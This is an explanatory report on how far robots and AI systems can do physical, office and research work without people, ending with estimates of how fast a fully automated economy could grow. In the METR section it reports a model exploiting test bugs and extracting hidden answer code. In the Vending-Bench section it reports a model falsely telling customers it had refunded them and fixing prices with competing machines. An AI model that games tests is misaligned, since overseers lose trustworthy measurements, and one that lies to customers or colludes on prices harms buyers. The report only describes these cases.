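| Smart Analytics Global | January to June 2026 | 19,100 | All shipments |
| Counterpoint | January to June 2026 | over 22,000 | All shipments |
| Chinese industry alliance | January to June 2026 | over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |

Counterpoint's figure for humanoid robot shipments in early 2026 is nearly four times its figure for the same months of 2025. Makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

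More than 80 percent of the 2025 installations were in China. Estimates for American makers are small and uncertain. Omdia estimates that Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics each shipped between 150 and 500 robots in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Counterpoint estimates Tesla's market share at almost 5 percent, which would be nearly 800 robots. AgiBot, the Shanghai company that sells the most, says it had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot's shipments since the start of 2025 add up to nearly as many.

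Most of these machines do no production work. In the first half of 2026, over 60 percent went to entertainment, performances, research and the recording of training data, and about 19 percent to reception, guiding and other services. Manufacturing took 13 percent, or fewer than 3,000 of the 22,000 robots, and warehousing took 5 percent. By comparison, factories install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

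Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Some of the work is useful and paid. AgiBot's robots load machines and do some assembly for Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Another Chinese company, Galbot, supplies robots to pharmacies it runs with the delivery company Meituan, and that project has moved from a trial to daily operation. But Counterpoint described factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage, and IFR writes that most humanoids do specialised tasks and often need a person to operate them remotely.

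Advertised prices for humanoid robots are already low. Binder gives about $13,500 for the G1, a child-sized humanoid made by Unitree, and reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size robot. Noetix, a Chinese company, sells one for under $1,600, but designed it to talk and move around rather than to do jobs. Robots for industrial work cost far more. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, says it sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan ($118 million), according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That is about $109,000 each, though the revenue may include software and support. The company's growth figure implies that it sold three in 2024.

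Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. At UBTECH's average price it would take five months, which would still be an excellent investment. Yet factories have bought few of these robots, which suggests that the robots cannot yet replace a worker hour for hour. The IFR also blames high training and maintenance costs and unfinished safety standards.

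Makers rarely publish how many hours their humanoids run between failures. The most detailed account of a long deployment comes from Figure, which said in November 2025 that its robots had worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in over 1,250 hours, which is less than one full-time employee works in a year. The forearm, where motors, wiring and heat share a very small space, failed most often, which fits Lee's worry about repair.

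Figure reports an average of 72 parts an hour. At that rate, a robot that misplaced one part in a hundred would need help about every 80 minutes. One person could look after several such robots, but the line would not run for a month without human help.

### How robots learn to move

Engineers used to program a robot's movements by hand. Many of the newest robots instead run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs commands for the motors. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet, so it can recognise a cup but has not learned how hard to grip one.

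For that, people operate robots by remote control (teleoperation), wearing a headset or holding a pair of handles, while a computer records what the cameras see and how the arms move. Training then adjusts the model until, given the same images, it roughly predicts the person's movements. Binder reports that systems trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Companies need a great many recordings, which is partly why so many humanoids go to research and data collection. Leju Robotics, for example, has supplied humanoids to several Chinese centres that produce such data.

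Robots trained by imitation become less reliable as tasks get longer. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that no recording covers, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong as well. Even without that effect, a robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 20-step job in only 36 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will finish 82 percent.

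Reinforcement learning is meant to fix some of this. The robot tries the task many times, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. This is slow on real machines, because robots break things and someone often has to put the objects back, so much of the training happens in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. Developers randomly vary the friction, weights and motor strengths so that the skill carries over to a real machine. This works well for walking and balance, but less well for cables, cloth and tight connectors, which are hard to simulate accurately.

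More recently, companies have begun adding "world models", which predict what will happen next as well as choosing a movement. Counterpoint says these help robots cope with changing surroundings and with tasks they have seen few or no examples of, but it gives no measurements.

Tests in unfamiliar places and on unfamiliar tasks show how much robots still cannot do. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, trained a model partly on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, and in 2025 tested it in new homes. The robots could often clear dishes or tidy a bedroom. In the company's tests, a model trained on enough different homes did almost as well in a new room as one trained in that room. Varied recordings therefore help robots work in new places, though the chores in these tests were familiar.

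The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest run by researchers at Stanford University, used longer tasks. Teams received 10,000 recordings of people steering a simulated robot through 50 household chores, and their models then attempted the same chores with the objects in new positions. Although the models had practised these chores, the winner scored about 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished chores. A simulated robot may fail for reasons that a real one would not, and newer models may do better.

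Robots perform much better when a company concentrates on one task. Late in 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot trained further by reinforcement learning had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The company chose the task and ran the demonstration itself, but many factory jobs also involve a single task. The BEHAVIOR result is more worrying for a self-sufficient economy, because a repair robot would meet a different fault each time.

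Binder thinks that better control is most of what robots need. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so machines can already do skilled work when something competent controls them. He adds that robot hands are better than the two-fingered hooks some amputees use to farm and weld. This is good evidence that clumsy hands can do a lot, but little evidence of how long the hands last, and people were nearby to fix the manipulators.

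### Warehouses and roads

Warehouses have automated moving goods much more than picking out individual items. Small wheeled robots slide under shelves and carry them to workers, and sorting machines send parcels to the right truck. People take individual items off the shelves, pack the awkward ones, unload trailers and free stuck robots. Amazon says it had 750,000 robots in 2023 and a million by July 2025. By then it also had a robot that could reach into a crowded shelf by touch. It still employed about 1.5 million people.

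The International Federation of Robotics counted 117,500 professional robots sold for transport and logistics in 2025, up 21 percent from 2024. The count covers only the 238 suppliers in its sample, so the true number is probably higher.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of machines doing a whole skilled job in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, says it provided about 4 million trips without a driver in 2024 and more than 14 million in 2025. Baidu, its largest Chinese competitor, claimed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. The cars do all the driving, but people clean, charge and repair them, and provide guidance when a car's software flags a confusing scene.

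In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed how much those answers matter. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but many first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. There were too few staff to keep up with the requests, so cars stopped in the road and the company suspended its service. In a world without people, the cars would need to be able to proceed without confirmation.

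Lee thinks Waymo will need years to replace most taxi drivers even though its technology works, because someone has to build the cars and get permission to run them. Driverless lorries are further behind. The American company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, then put an observer back in the cab at the request of the lorry's manufacturer. The system did the driving, and people at each end loaded and refuelled the lorry.

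### Mines, ports and farms

Some open-pit mines have run driverless trucks for more than 15 years. In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto uses them to haul iron ore, which driverless trains then carry to the coast. Staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Mines suit driverless trucks because the company owns the roads and can keep everyone else off them. By one industry count, the number of driverless haul trucks roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, to about 2,000. In 2025 the Chinese state company Huaneng began using 100 electric ones at a single coal mine.

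The trucks move rock that people have drilled and blasted. Mechanics replace the trucks' tyres, which are taller than a person, and the teeth on the excavator buckets. Underground mines are harder to automate because of narrow tunnels and falling rock.

At the newest container ports, such as the terminals on Rotterdam's Maasvlakte, driverless vehicles carry containers between the ship and the storage yard, and automatic cranes stack them. Operators in a control room supervise the cranes that reach over the ship and usually take over for the last few metres. On deck, workers called lashers fasten and release the steel rods and locks that hold the containers in place. Ports automate slowly because refitting a busy terminal means closing part of it, and most of the highly automated terminals were built that way from the start.

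Farms have automated driving in large, flat fields. Satellite guidance steers many tractors to within a few centimetres, and in 2022 the American manufacturer John Deere announced a tractor that ploughs with nobody in the cab. The farmer brings it to the field and starts it from a phone. Robots also milk cows on thousands of dairy farms. Spraying has changed fastest. The Chinese drone maker DJI, which launched its first farm drone in 2015, claimed that about 400,000 were in use by the end of 2024. Someone still has to refill each drone's tank and change its batteries. People pick most soft fruit by hand, because ripe fruit is hidden behind leaves and bruises easily.

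### Chip plants and power stations

In a large fab, vehicles running on rails under the ceiling carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and software decides where each box goes next. Nobody needs to touch a wafer in normal production. Staff still clean chambers, replace worn parts, retune machines whose results have drifted, and find out why batches failed. Engineers from equipment makers often work on site for years. TSMC expects its first three fabs in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people, which suggests that recent advances in AI have not yet made new fabs much less dependent on staff.

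Automation varies more among power stations than within any other sector here. Operators run many hydroelectric dams from a distant control room, and a solar park can generate power for weeks with nobody on site. A gas plant needs a small crew at all hours. A nuclear plant may bring in a thousand extra workers every 18 to 24 months to replace fuel and inspect the reactor. The mix is shifting towards solar, which needs the fewest workers. China alone added about 87 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2022 and 277 gigawatts in 2024.

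Installing solar panels takes more labor than running them, although some companies now use robots to lift the panels into place while a crew finishes the job. Drones inspect power lines for the people who repair them.

### What no machine yet handles alone

Most of the tasks that still need people, from mining ore to finishing a robot, are irregular ones. Machines can already do part of some of these tasks.

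| Job | What machines do now | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and maintaining a mine | Haul rock, drill to a plan | Place explosives, replace worn steel, recover stuck machines |
| Building a factory or power station | Dig, lift and carry | Wire and plumb the building, install and adjust the equipment |
| Running a fab | Move and process wafers | Repair tools and trace faults |
| Assembling a robot | Machine the parts, drive screws, place chips | Thread cables, fit connectors, correct bad assemblies |
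| Switching to a new product | Simulate the new line | Rebuild fixtures, test and retune |
| Maintaining the robots | Report faults, and in one UBTECH model change the battery | Find the worn part, remove it and fit another |

Repair affects every other job, since all robots wear out. No company is known to routinely have its robots repaired by other robots. Until one does, a machine economy could run only as long as its spare machines lasted. A solar park might keep running for months and a dark factory until its parts ran out, but most humanoids would stop within hours, when their batteries went flat.

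## How far AI has taken over office work, research and management

Running a machine economy would also involve deciding where to dig new mines, designing better motors, ordering spare parts, agreeing prices and dropping failing plans. People do most of this work at desks, and AI systems have improved at desk work much faster than robots have at manual work. By late 2026, AI systems could finish many computer tasks that take a skilled person a full day. People still chose most of the tasks, checked the results and ran the organisations.

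### Time horizons

METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks, six times each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers then fit a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

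p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where p is the system's chance of finishing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the system's 50 percent time horizon. If *b* is 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance of finishing a 3-hour task and a 20 percent chance of finishing a 48-hour one. The system's own working time doesn't enter into it, and is usually several times shorter than a person's.

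| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

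The first four rows come from a table METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since the start of 2024. Cotra guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too conservative.

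METR's newest time-horizon measurements are unreliable because it is running out of tasks that the best systems fail. Of the 228 tasks in its January set, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated how long the others take. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Cheating makes AI time horizons even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't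 consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Outside statisticians have also reanalyzed the earlier data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the growth after GPT-4 required relatively little improvement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons, unless METR gave its hardest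 tasks to its strongest testers, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

METR updated its tests in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on skills that matter for AI research. The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that judgement lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff, the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

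One likely reason is the way developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs quick feedback on each attempt, which a computer can provide for code or a mathematical proof. It takes years to find out whether a new mine was in the right place. A machine economy would face many such decisions, and METR's main tests provide little evidence of how well AI would make them.

### From test tasks to real work

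OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published the most detailed figures on how well AI systems do the work that employees give them. According to its *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using a computer, finished a growing share of research tasks without help between March and October. The share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

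The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks these figures discredit the usual forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times testers who are new to the project, and someone who knows it might need as little as a tenth of the time. Even then, the extrapolated horizons would be three or four times as long.

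The disagreement looks smaller when OpenAI's percentages are put into METR's curve, with the middle of each range as the task length. The 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80 percent horizon only rises from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because it uses two points for each month and extrapolates to shorter tasks, but it matches Naam's own figure for October. Agents got better at long tasks at roughly the pace METR would predict, but they kept failing at a fair number of short ones. The progress on long tasks matters more for a business with people on hand to catch the failures, while the failures on short tasks matter more for an economy without people.

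In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, covers a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including 3D models, architectural drawings, videos, games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours and cost about $200. People compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Many of the failed projects were unfinished or came as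 damaged files. That result is a year old and models have improved greatly since, so it is best read as a starting point. But models of that generation already had time horizons of several hours, so the result does show how much performance on test tasks can differ from performance on complete projects.

### Running a business

A few companies have put AI systems in charge of small shops. In 2025 Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system, while people from Andon Labs, a testing company, filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

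Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models and reported in December 2025 that weeks with losses had become rare. Much of the improvement came from stricter procedures, such as requiring the model to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI system as chief executive helped less. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal, who tried a similar machine in their newsroom that month, persuaded it to give away its stock and buy them a PlayStation.

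Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, the best result up to then. It also falsely told customers it had refunded them, and fixed prices with competing machines.

Setting prices is perhaps the part of trade that machines have taken over furthest. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which even simple pricing algorithms, each learning separately, came to charge more than they would have under competition. It also cites evidence from petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Nobody has shown an AI system running a factory or a mine, where a bad order can stop production for weeks and real suppliers can sue.

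### AI's part in AI research

AI companies have most reason to automate their own research, and they have automated it further than any other kind of office work. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Since October 2025 the company's models have improved on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and attributed most of it to AI. METR also says, in extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that it wouldn't be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3, and that AI helps mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

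Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. He defended the removals, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR gets this kind of access only because the company allows it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

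Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a factor above two plausible, but that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

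Some of the speed-up has other explanations. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported far higher gains, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That could be consistent with a doubling of the company's overall pace. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. But self-reports can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. AI made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved enormously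 since then, so the experiment doesn't measure AI's current effect on productivity.

Random assignment can still measure progress between models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a program that fine-tunes a language model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal, and it did not compare working with AI to working without it.

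Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, argues in *Automating AI Research* that most AI research is like that task, because the field mostly moves forward by making a working system bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Models are already good at such work. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The models' average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Models do less well at the broader job of improving small language models after their initial training, where the best AI systems achieved about half the gain that human researchers did. In May 2026 Clark thought it more than 60 percent likely that an AI system would be able to build its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028.

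His case depends on how much of research is engineering. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that models designed, which suggests that choosing what to work on is harder to automate and that people will probably keep doing it for longer. OpenAI's researchers also report that models have weaknesses in judgement and in planning experiments. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished often contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In June METR didn't think GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. That is compatible with Cotra's view that research is close to adequacy, a much lower bar.

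### Use and output in ordinary firms

Most American businesses don't use AI. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a sample of about 1.2 million firms. The share that said they used AI in any part of the business rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Each firm counts once, however small, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is higher. The survey also doesn't distinguish between a shop that drafts its adverts with a chatbot and a bank that automates its back office.

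Studies of single tasks in real firms have found clear gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour than those still waiting for it, and the newest agents gained the most.

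Programming has changed more than any other occupation, but the gains in coding have only partly carried through to finished software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Hao He and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with about 1,400 similar projects that hadn't. The adopters wrote code much faster at first, but the advantage disappeared after a couple of months. Their code remained about 40 percent more complex, and automatic checks flagged about 30 percent more problems in it. More complex code is slower to change, which may be why the gain faded.

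In all of these settings, AI speeds up individual steps much more than it increases finished output, because people still have to decide what to make, check it, fit it together and persuade somebody to use it. Better models might take over those steps too, and OpenAI's rising success rates suggest they are taking over some. But a company that writes nearly three times as much code and releases only 30 percent more software still depends heavily on its staff.

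### Jobs, pay and the labour share

If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, employment in the jobs most exposed to it should fall. Employment in those jobs hasn't fallen for most workers, but it may have for young ones. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University use payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. In 2025 they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, the gap between these young workers and their peers had widened to 19 percent.

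Remote work is a rival explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are done on a computer, and so are the jobs that moved out of the office after 2020. New staff learn by sitting near experienced ones, so a firm whose experienced people work from home has less reason to hire beginners. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* that software engineers at a large company got 22 percent more feedback on their code when their whole team worked in the same building. In 2025 the Stanford researchers left out jobs that people can do from home and still found a gap among the rest, such as bank tellers. This suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation, but such jobs are a small and unusual part of exposed work, and the test doesn't show how much of the gap among programmers comes from each cause.

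Recent graduates are having a harder time finding work than they used to. Americans aged 22 to 27 with a degree had an unemployment rate of 5.7 percent in late 2025, compared with about 4.2 percent for all workers, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Recent graduates used to have the lower rate, but the reversal began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI can't have started it.

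Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved an average of about 3 percent of their working time. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Their data end in 2024, before agents could do hours of work unaided.

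The labour share in American businesses outside farming fell to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. A fall is consistent with machines replacing workers, but the long decline was already well under way by 2010, before firms had language models to replace anyone with. AI can therefore account for at most the latest part of the fall.

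## How fast machine industry could reproduce itself

As long as every factory, mine and power station needs people, the number of people limits how fast output can grow. At today's pace of about 3 percent a year, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. A haulage firm with 100 drivers and 100 lorries gains almost nothing from another 100 lorries, and a country that doubled its factories without adding workers would leave many of the factories idle. Binder points out that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest only to replace worn-out equipment and buildings.

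Suppose, using invented but roughly realistic numbers, that a country's machines and buildings are worth three years of output and a twentieth of them wear out each year. Replacing them takes 15 percent of output. If people save 20 percent, the remaining 5 percent adds to a stock worth 60 times as much, so the stock grows by less than 2 percent a year. People could save more, but without anyone to run the extra machines, each would earn less than the one before.

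Once machines can do every job, labour can be manufactured like other equipment. A haulage firm, for example, can order robot drivers along with its lorries. Growth is then limited by how quickly machines, buildings and robots can produce another set of themselves.

### The maximum growth rate

In the invented economy with two industries, making one machine uses up 0.3 machines and 0.4 units of energy, and making one unit of energy uses up 0.2 machines and 0.1 units of energy. Making one of each therefore uses up 0.5 machines and 0.5 units of energy, half the output. If the economy made 100 of each last year and puts all of that back into production, it makes 200 of each this year, 400 next year and 800 the year after.

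Other proportions do worse, because one of the two goods runs short.

| Energy made per machine | Growth the machines allow | Growth the energy allows | Growth of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 43% | 233% | 43% |

The best mix is the one in which both goods allow the same growth. If the economy makes *x* machines and *y* units of energy and grows by a fraction *g* each year, then

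*x* = (1 + *g*)(0.3*x* + 0.2*y*) and *y* = (1 + *g*)(0.4*x* + 0.1*y*).

If *m* stands for 1/(1 + *g*), these equations have a solution only if *m*² − 0.4*m* − 0.05 = 0. The positive root is 0.5, so *g* is 1, or 100 percent a year, and *x* equals *y*. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum growth rate for any number of industries. The 100 percent rate is possible only if people consume nothing. If they took a quarter of the machines and a quarter of the energy, output would grow by 50 percent a year.

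An economy that starts with the wrong mix can change it. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, any sufficiently long growth plan should move to the best mix and stay there most of the time. Getting there from today's economy would take several years.

### A calculation from American industry

Binder did the same calculation with real data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series he began in 2026. He assumes that AI and robots can do every job and that nothing else about production changes. A steel mill, for example, still uses the same ore, power and equipment for each tonne of steel, but robots do the work.

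In the two-industry example, machines disappear in the course of a year's production. Real machines last for years, so Binder has to count the equipment that an industry needs as well as the materials it uses up. With only one good, the formula would be

*g* = (1 − *a* − *dk*) / *k*

where *a* is the materials used per dollar of output, *k* is the value of the equipment and buildings needed to produce a dollar of output a year, and *d* is the fraction of them that wears out each year. If *a* is 0.4, *k* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, each dollar of output leaves 52 cents for new equipment, and *g* is 0.65 a year. Running the same equipment twice as many hours halves *k*. If the equipment still wears out at the same rate per year, *g* rises to 1.4. Working machines harder therefore matters a great deal.

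Binder replaces *a*, *k* and *d* with tables covering 398 American industries. The figures for materials come from the government's 2017 input-output tables, and those for equipment, buildings and wear come from its records of fixed assets. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and buildings lose 2 to 4 percent. Binder adds roads, water systems and publicly owned power utilities because private industry also needs them, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He assumes the country has no foreign trade, so it has to make what it now imports. The records of fixed assets cover only about 70 broad industries, so similar industries share one figure for equipment per dollar of output.

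Binder then considers four levels of equipment use, based mostly on a Census Bureau survey of factories. At current use, plants run as they do now. At full production, no machine stands idle during existing shifts. At emergency use, plants run around the clock, as in a war, but stop for maintenance and to let machines cool. At the theoretical maximum, they never stop. He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two levels, because robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people do.

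The table gives results from his 9 May 2026 revision, which lowered the rates moderately. The growth rates compound continuously, so at rate *g* output doubles in 0.69/*g* years. A rate of 0.56, for example, raises output by 75 percent in a year.

| Equipment use | Free labour | Central costs of robots and computing | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
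| Full production | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

These rates assume that machines wear out with age, regardless of how heavily they are used. If they wore out in proportion to their output, the rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency use and about 9 points lower at the theoretical maximum.

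### What robots and computing cost

The central case assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works as many hours as about four people. The robot's AI runs in a data centre, as does the AI that replaces office workers. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a thousand trillion computing operations a second is probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight chips, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, costs about $425,000 and would replace about 130 workers. On those figures, it pays for itself in about a week.

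Even if a robot pays for itself in weeks, the economy takes longer to double because the robots also need factories, furnaces and machine tools. At the maximum growth rate, the economy mostly makes buildings, metal and heavy equipment. Construction makes up nearly a fifth of output, compared with less than 5 percent today, and machinery about a sixth, 16 times its current share. Robots make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent.

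If the robot body and the computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls by about two-fifths, which at current use lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. In August, Binder wrote that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference, but his own table seems to show otherwise. The tenfold test also doesn't cover the full possible range for computing. Carlsmith's plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how much computing an AI system that could do every job would need, because nobody has built one. Still, an economy that doubled every two years would be growing more than ten times as fast as today's.

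Results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He excluded Ireland and Britain from the median because of problems with their data. The coarser tables give 0.54 for the United States instead of 0.61, so he puts the typical country at close to 0.6. He did not have detailed enough data for China, which has the most factory robots.

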